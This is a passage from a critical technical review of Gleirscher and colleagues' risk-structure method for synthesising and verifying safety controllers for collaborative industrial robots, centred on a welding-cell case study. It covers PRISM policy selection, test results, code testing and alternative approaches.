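For independent losses f and g, they propose an extra factor h with a raised interval, here [10, 24). The constraint "{f, g} causes h" activates h, and the constraint "h excludes {f, g}" deactivates f and g so that only the raised interval counts.

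The repair needs more care than the article suggests. Under the article's description of "causes" for sets, activating one factor in the set is enough, so a single loss would already count as [10, 24). Under the printed formula, h has to become active only if both factors become active in the same step, so two losses in succession might never trigger it. The engineer needs a constraint that activates h whenever both losses are present, in either order.

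The number of extra factors also grows quickly with the number of losses. Three independent losses need four extra factors, one for each pair and one for all three together. Ten losses need 1,013.

Adding the intervals of all active factors would avoid this, and Theorem 1 would still hold, because removing a factor can never increase a sum of non-negative numbers. Addition would also break the tie in the car example, giving [5, 18) for the near-collision alone and [12, 47) for the state with all three factors. But the sum overcounts losses that factors share, and in this example it counts harm to the same driver three times. The hull undercounts separate losses, so the choice between the two depends on which consequences the factors share. Gleirscher and colleagues mention interval addition as a basis for other orders and leave the details to future work.

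### Local, regional and global safety

A *local* evaluation compares two risk states, for example before and after a response. This can be short-sighted. The robot's slippery grabber has the interval [2, 6), and excessive pressure has [3, 8). If squeezing harder stops the slipping but raises the pressure too far, the result is worse under the strong order. A controller that accepted only improvements would let the object slip, even though it could have squeezed harder and then limited the pressure.

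For a *regional* evaluation, Gleirscher and colleagues consider the set reach(σ, P) of all risk states that the process P can reach from σ, including σ itself. A state is regionally safest if no other state in the set is safer, and most hazardous if no other is more hazardous. Under the full or relaxed order, there may be several safest states that can't be ranked against each other. If the set contains only σ, the process can't reduce the risk further.

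A *global* evaluation uses the strong order, which can compare any two states, so there is always a lowest reachable level of risk. Several states may share that level. Gleirscher and colleagues see the existence of a lowest level as a precondition for deriving finite policies that bring the machine to a safest state and keep it there.

The controller may not be able to bring about a safest state in reach(σ, P), because the set includes states that the process can reach only through further endangerments or through luck. In 2017, Gleirscher and Kugele were stricter and removed all endangerments from the model before looking for the "safest possible state", so that only mitigations could lead there.

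Fixed intervals are useful for analysis at design time, but Gleirscher and his co-authors expected in 2021 that most machines would need to estimate severity while running. The controller could then trigger a mitigation when the severity crosses a threshold the engineer has set as unacceptable.

### Choosing the least bad outcome

A machine that can rank every outcome can also choose between harms. Gleirscher and colleagues discuss this with the tram problem, better known as the trolley problem, in which every available action leads to an unacceptable outcome. In Philippa Foot's original case, the driver of a runaway tram can steer only towards five people or towards one. A machine with a linear mitigation order would choose the action with the least severe expected outcome. Gleirscher and colleagues call this negative utilitarianism, the view that one should minimise harm.

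The label fits the strong order only loosely, because a negative utilitarian would add up the harm to everyone affected, whereas the convex hull records only the worst single harm. If every death had the same interval, the order would rank five deaths the same as one, unless the engineer had added factors for the combined losses.

Critics of utilitarian ethics object that it oversimplifies such decisions because people can't reliably predict an action's good and bad effects. In a risk structure, this objection applies to the severity estimates, and Gleirscher and colleagues accept that a linear order resolves every choice by disputable criteria. They also consider the opposite position, that if all groups of people are equal, a person or machine facing a tram problem should perhaps decide at random.

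Gleirscher and his co-authors propose that a machine should make tram problems unlikely to arise. An engineer can model the preconditions of a tram problem as risk factors, and the machine can take conservative measures before any high-severity factor becomes active. For instance, a car might slow down when it can't see whether someone is about to step into the road. The researchers describe this approach as complementing utilitarian ethics with Kantian ethics, and call the result rule utilitarianism.

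This is good engineering advice, and it means that engineers need to rank terrible outcomes less often. But it works only for dilemmas whose preconditions someone has listed, and the engineer still has to decide how much delay or lost work a conservative measure is worth. If a dilemma arises anyway, the machine will do something, even if it just carries on. Gleirscher and colleagues say that how likely tram problems are still needs investigation, and they keep the rest of their theory independent of the choice of mitigation order.

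## Deriving and checking a safety controller

To build a safety controller from a risk structure, an engineer must decide which response the machine should make in each situation. YAP helps by turning the risk structure into part of a probabilistic model, from which a model checker can select a controller.

*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) applies the method to a model of a welding cell at a UK company. An operator puts a work piece on a shared workbench, and a robot arm takes it to a spot welder in a safeguarded area and brings it back after welding. A light barrier detects anyone reaching across the bench, and a range finder detects anyone approaching the welder. Stopping the cell whenever either sensor triggers would interrupt production, so Gleirscher and Calinescu wanted a controller that can choose milder responses and resume work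 afterwards.

### The twelve steps

Gleirscher's 2020 guide to YAP divides the work into twelve steps:

| Stage | Steps | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 1 | models the actions of the robot, the welder and the operator |
| Risk | 2–5 | divides the process into activities, lists the hazards of each, and scores the risk of actions and of changes in activity or safety mode |
| Chance | 6 | adds probabilities of human error, sensor failure and accidents |
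| Mitigation | 7–8 | designs a response to each hazard, then alternatives |
| Synthesis | 9–12 | scores productivity and other goals, generates the combined model, selects a controller and verifies it |

In step 1 the engineer writes each action as a command for PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. A command has a condition and an update. For instance, the arm can move to the workbench if the safety mode permits it, the arm is not already there, and there is a work piece to collect or deliver. The update changes the arm's location.

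The engineer turns the hazards into risk factors, then gives every action a risk score that counts only while a hazard is active. When a person is close to the working welder, moving the arm to the bench scores 5 and a welding step scores 10.

Step 5 compares the safety modes. Gleirscher's scores for the cell amount to a ranking, in which each level is one unit safer than the one before:

1. normal operation
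2. speed and separation monitoring, in which the arm adapts its speed to a person's distance
3. hand guidance, or power and force limiting
4. monitored stop, in which the arm keeps its power but does not work alongside a person in the shared space
5. full stop

YAP uses this ranking to settle conflicts between hazard responses that need the same equipment. A response may change the mode only if the risk does not rise. If the arm has stopped because of one hazard, the response to another can't set it moving again. But hand guidance ranks equally with power and force limiting, so between these two modes, the response to one hazard can replace the mode set for another. The engineer has to check that the change is acceptable for both hazards.

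For step 6, Gleirscher assumes that the operator enters the cell in 20 per cent of the cases where they should not, and that the range finder misses 5 per cent of entries. In a paper from the same year, Gleirscher and Calinescu put the probability of this operator error at 10 per cent. They had no data from an industrial application and describe their probabilities as best guesses.

### One hazard from detection to the return to work

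The factor "human arm and robot on shared workbench" shows what steps 3 and 7 produce. It requires another factor, a person's arm on the workbench, and it prevents the factor for a person close to the welder. Its phases change as follows:

| Change of phase | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| inactive → active | the robot arm is at the bench and something interrupts the light barrier | the controller registers the hazard |
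| active → mitigated | the controller has registered the hazard | the arm goes into a monitored stop and a warning asks the operator to leave the bench |
| mitigated → inactive | the operator is no longer at the bench | the warning ends and the arm returns to normal operation |

YAP overrides the last response if another hazard would make normal operation unsafe. For example, while someone is still in the safeguarded area, a command generated by YAP selects speed and separation monitoring instead. The model also includes the possibility of failure, with a 1 per cent chance of an accident if the operator puts down a work piece while the hazard is present.

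The controller detects the hazard through the light barrier, but the condition for returning to work refers to the operator's actual location. A real controller has only sensor readings of that location, so the model leaves out the case in which the arm restarts because a sensor no longer detects the operator. In addition, the controller detects the hazard only during normal operation. The arm can also move to the bench in two of the restricted modes, and if it meets the operator there, the model does not register the hazard.

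### Selecting a policy

A Markov decision process adds the probabilities that the 2021 algebra leaves out. It has states, an initial state, actions, and a function that assigns a probability to each possible next state for a chosen action. For example, when the operator enters the cell, the function assigns probability 0.95 to a state in which the range finder has detected them and 0.05 to one in which it has not.

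The process can allow several actions in the same state. For example, Gleirscher provides three responses to a person in the safeguarded area: speed and separation monitoring, a monitored stop and a full stop. A *policy* π assigns one action to each state. The only uncertainty left is then random, so PRISM can calculate the probability of an accident. The controller is the part of the policy that covers the controller's own actions. One entry says, in effect, "in state 510, switch on the warning at the workbench and go to state 511".

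To select a policy, the engineer combines a performance goal with a safety limit:

maximise E_π[productivity] subject to E_π[severity] ≤ s

Each E_π is the expected total score of the actions taken under π, and the engineer chooses the limit s. A further condition can limit the probability of reaching a hazard. With several goals, PRISM searches for *Pareto-optimal* policies, which cannot be improved on one goal without worsening another. The choice between responses depends on these scores and does not use the algebra's mitigation orders.

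PRISM could not handle every combination of goals and limits in one query, so step 12 checks the selected policy separately. Gleirscher and Calinescu's list of properties includes basic tests of the model, such as whether a hazard can occur and whether production can finish. Without the hazard test, a controller might pass only because nothing dangerous ever happens in the model. Other properties concern detection, recovery and the probability of an accident.

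The printed formula for immediate detection is too weak:

A F(ζ → A X f)

Here ζ means that the sensor reports hazard f, A means "on every run", F "at some point" and X "in the next step". Because the sensor reports nothing at the start, the formula is already true then, even if the controller never reacts later. *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) uses G, "at every point", instead of F, which gives the intended meaning.

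### Results of the 2020 study

Gleirscher and Calinescu tested the method on seven models, each adding one hazard or accident to the one before. They searched each model for three kinds of policy:

- (a) makes the most use of the controller's potential to reduce risk, as a stress test
- (b) maximises productivity
- (c) makes the best use of the controller in terms of effort and nuisance to the operator

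Policies (a) and (b) also had to maximise the probability of finishing the tasks. For each policy, Gleirscher and Calinescu calculated the probability of returning to safety without an accident from each hazardous state. The table gives the average over these states, with the lowest value in brackets where it differs:

| Factor added | Risk states | States in the full model | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
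| person close to welder | 3 | 322 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| person in safeguarded area | 5 | 930 | 66% (7%) | 88% (0%) | 98% (95%) |
| injury from welding sparks | 8 | 1,088 | 29% (0%) | 80% (0%) | 100% |
| person and robot at bench | 16 | 7,675 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| person at bench, robot away | 36 | 21,281 | 100% | 71% (0%) | 100% |
| robot touches person | 50 | 21,965 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
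| harsh collision | 122 | 21,670 | 94% (0%) | 72% (0%) | 100% |

The models were small enough to analyse quickly. YAP needed at most 162 milliseconds and PRISM less than a minute per search. Gleirscher and Calinescu manually inspected the graphs of policies with fewer than 1,000 states, which covers only the first two models.

The perfect scores in column (c) are limited evidence that the controller is effective, because PRISM chose the actions of the operator, robot and welder as well as the controller's. A policy could therefore avoid accidents partly by choosing safe actions for the operator. Search (c) also rewarded only the controller's actions, which in effect let the controller act first. Gleirscher and Calinescu justify this on the grounds that a controller acts faster than a person, but acknowledge that a high score for the policy does not show that the controller is effective.

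Column (b) shows why a performance goal needs a safety limit. In four of the seven models, the most productive policy makes an accident certain from at least one hazardous state. None of the three searches set a limit on risk or severity, so the experiment did not test the combination of goal and limit that the method is meant to offer.

Gleirscher and Calinescu also list assumptions about the sensors. Their model reduces the operator's position to four areas and relies on the tracking system to identify the right one. They assume that operators are trained and make mistakes but do not act maliciously.

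### The later version of the robot study

In their 2021 preprint, Gleirscher and colleagues changed the model so that the controller gets a turn after every event and the operator's remaining choices are random rather than chosen by the optimisation. A tool called EvoChecker then searches for good controllers. If none meets the limits, EvoChecker relaxes the limits and still returns a controller, so the engineer has to check the result against the original limits. Gleirscher, Calinescu, Douthwaite and colleagues (2022) published a journal version under the same title in *Science of Computer Programming*.

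For a model with three hazards, the controller raised the average probability of avoiding an accident from 87 to 97 per cent, but the lowest probability stayed at 63 per cent. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the controller reduces accidents by 77 per cent, but their average is not an accident rate because it counts every hazardous state equally, however rarely the cell enters it.

They also compared responses to two of the hazards, using their own scores for productivity and risk:

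| Person and robot at bench | Person in safeguarded area | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | full stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| limit power and force | full stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| full stop | limit power and force | 46.26 | 49 |
| full stop | monitor speed and separation | 48.15 | 59 |
| limit power and force | limit power and force | 49.90 | 58 |
| limit power and force | monitor speed and separation | 51.42 | 68 |
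| no controller | no controller | 64.19 | 291 |

The most productive controller achieves about 39 per cent more productivity than one that always stops, but 20 per cent less than having no controller (the preprint gives this loss as 25 per cent, which doesn't match its figures). An engineer can discard the fourth option, because the fifth is more productive and less risky. Moving from the second option to the third raises productivity by only 3 per cent but makes the risk more than five times as high.

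Gleirscher and colleagues then ran a controller in a *digital twin*, a detailed simulation that can exchange data with the real equipment. In 100 tests, a simulated operator reached across the bench and walked to the welder, with random waiting times. The controller detected and mitigated the hazards in every test. The longest control cycle took about 40 milliseconds.

The controller failed in a further scenario with two operators. While one was at the bench, the other walked up to the active welder, and the controller neither warned him nor stopped the welder. The constraints assumed a single operator, who could not be in both places. Gleirscher and colleagues included this case to show the limits of the model but considered it irrelevant to the actual process. Covid-19 restrictions prevented them from testing the controller in the physical replica at the University of Sheffield.

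### Testing the generated code

A verified policy is a table of abstract states and actions. Before a machine can use it, a code generator has to translate the states into sensor conditions and the actions into control signals. A mistake in this translation could make the running controller differ from the verified policy, and the code generator is hard to verify.

In *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, Gleirscher and Peleska (2021) propose testing the generated code against a simpler model. YAP translates the selected controller into both C++ code and a finite state machine whose states are risk states. The machine specifies which output should follow each input in each state. The H-Method, an existing technique, then derives a *complete* test suite from this machine. Under stated assumptions, a program passes all the tests if and only if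 it is correct.

The main assumption is that the code has as many control states as the reference machine. A faulty controller that responded correctly to the first thousand hazards and ignored the next would need extra states to keep count, and a test suite designed for a smaller program could miss the fault. Gleirscher and Peleska therefore use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to check the number of control states and to check that the program contains the right conditions. If both checks succeed, passing the suite proves that the code and the reference machine respond identically to every sequence of inputs.

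The test tools could also be wrong. To see whether the test set-up would hide errors, Gleirscher and Peleska deliberately alter the code and check that the tests catch each change that affects its behaviour. They also propose an independent program to check that the test suite is complete.

Their paper describes work in progress and reports no test counts or fault-detection rates for the welding cell. The proof also covers only the controller software and assumes that engineers have already validated the model of the cell, so code with the two-operator flaw could pass every test.

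### Later applications

In *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot* (2022), Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues extended the work to a robot that moves between machines. They belonged to the same research project, CSI:Cobot, but added hazards and responses to a diagram of the tasks and translated it into a Markov chain, without using YAP or risk factors. Their search covered 456,976 combinations of settings in just under an hour.

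They tried one resulting controller in a digital twin. In the published log, the operator reaches the robot's work area at 19:46:00, and the controller requests a stop at 19:46:14. The robot was idle throughout, but the 14-second delay would have mattered if it had been moving. Stefanakos and colleagues planned to test the controller on the physical robot next.

Gleirscher and Calinescu also wrote *Verification of deciding requirements*, a guide for practitioners that they expect to be useful beyond manufacturing. These publications document use by Gleirscher and his project partners, and none reports a trial by an independent team or a controller in regular service.

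### The modelling effort

YAP generates commands automatically, but the engineer still has to write the process model, the hazards, the responses and all the scores. YAP inserts its commands at marked places in the PRISM model, so the commands and the model have to use the same variables. Gleirscher warns that this takes "substantial knowledge of the process model". PRISM also requires the engineer to remove loops in which scores could accumulate forever, which is laborious in large models.

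The probabilities are a harder problem because more modelling effort can't replace missing data. Gleirscher and colleagues respond that their results depend more on which activity or mode is more dangerous than on exact numbers. This is reasonable when comparing two responses, but an engineer who must keep the probability of an accident below a fixed limit needs accurate numbers. The DFG project summary proposed another form of checking, an automatic translation from YAP into the CSP notation used by the refinement checker FDR. That could help verify the order of events, but the engineer would still have to find the probabilities.

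### Other ways to build the controller

Machin and colleagues at the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse developed SMOF, a monitoring framework that does not require probabilities. The engineer starts with a safety rule, for example that a robot arm must move slowly whenever a person is close. States that break the rule are catastrophic, those just before them are warning states, and the rest are safe. SMOF searches for interventions in the warning states that make the catastrophic states unreachable but still let the robot do its work.

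This gives the engineer an explicit safety margin. In YAP, the engineer has to add the margin as another factor, such as "person at bench, robot away", which the controller can mitigate before the arm arrives. Risk structures offer more when hazards depend on one another, when several responses have different drawbacks, or when the return to work needs its own conditions. For a few clear rules with reliable sensors, SMOF's approach is simpler and its guarantee is easier to interpret.

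Risk-aware planners choose the machine's ordinary actions to minimise expected risk, often together with time or energy. A planner could send the arm to the bench when the operator is unlikely to be there, whereas a safety controller usually acts only once a hazard appears. With a separate controller, though, engineers can trace its responses to the hazard analysis and test it without testing the whole planner. Both approaches can allow a small chance of severe harm in return for better performance, since YAP's policies also rely on expected scores. In either case, the engineer needs a separate limit on the probability of the worst accidents.

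Game-based methods treat the operator as an opponent and look for a controller that succeeds whatever the operator does within the model. They would avoid the convenient operator behaviour that weakened the 2020 results. Gleirscher and colleagues used Markov models partly because the algorithms are more efficient, but named games as a next step for their method.
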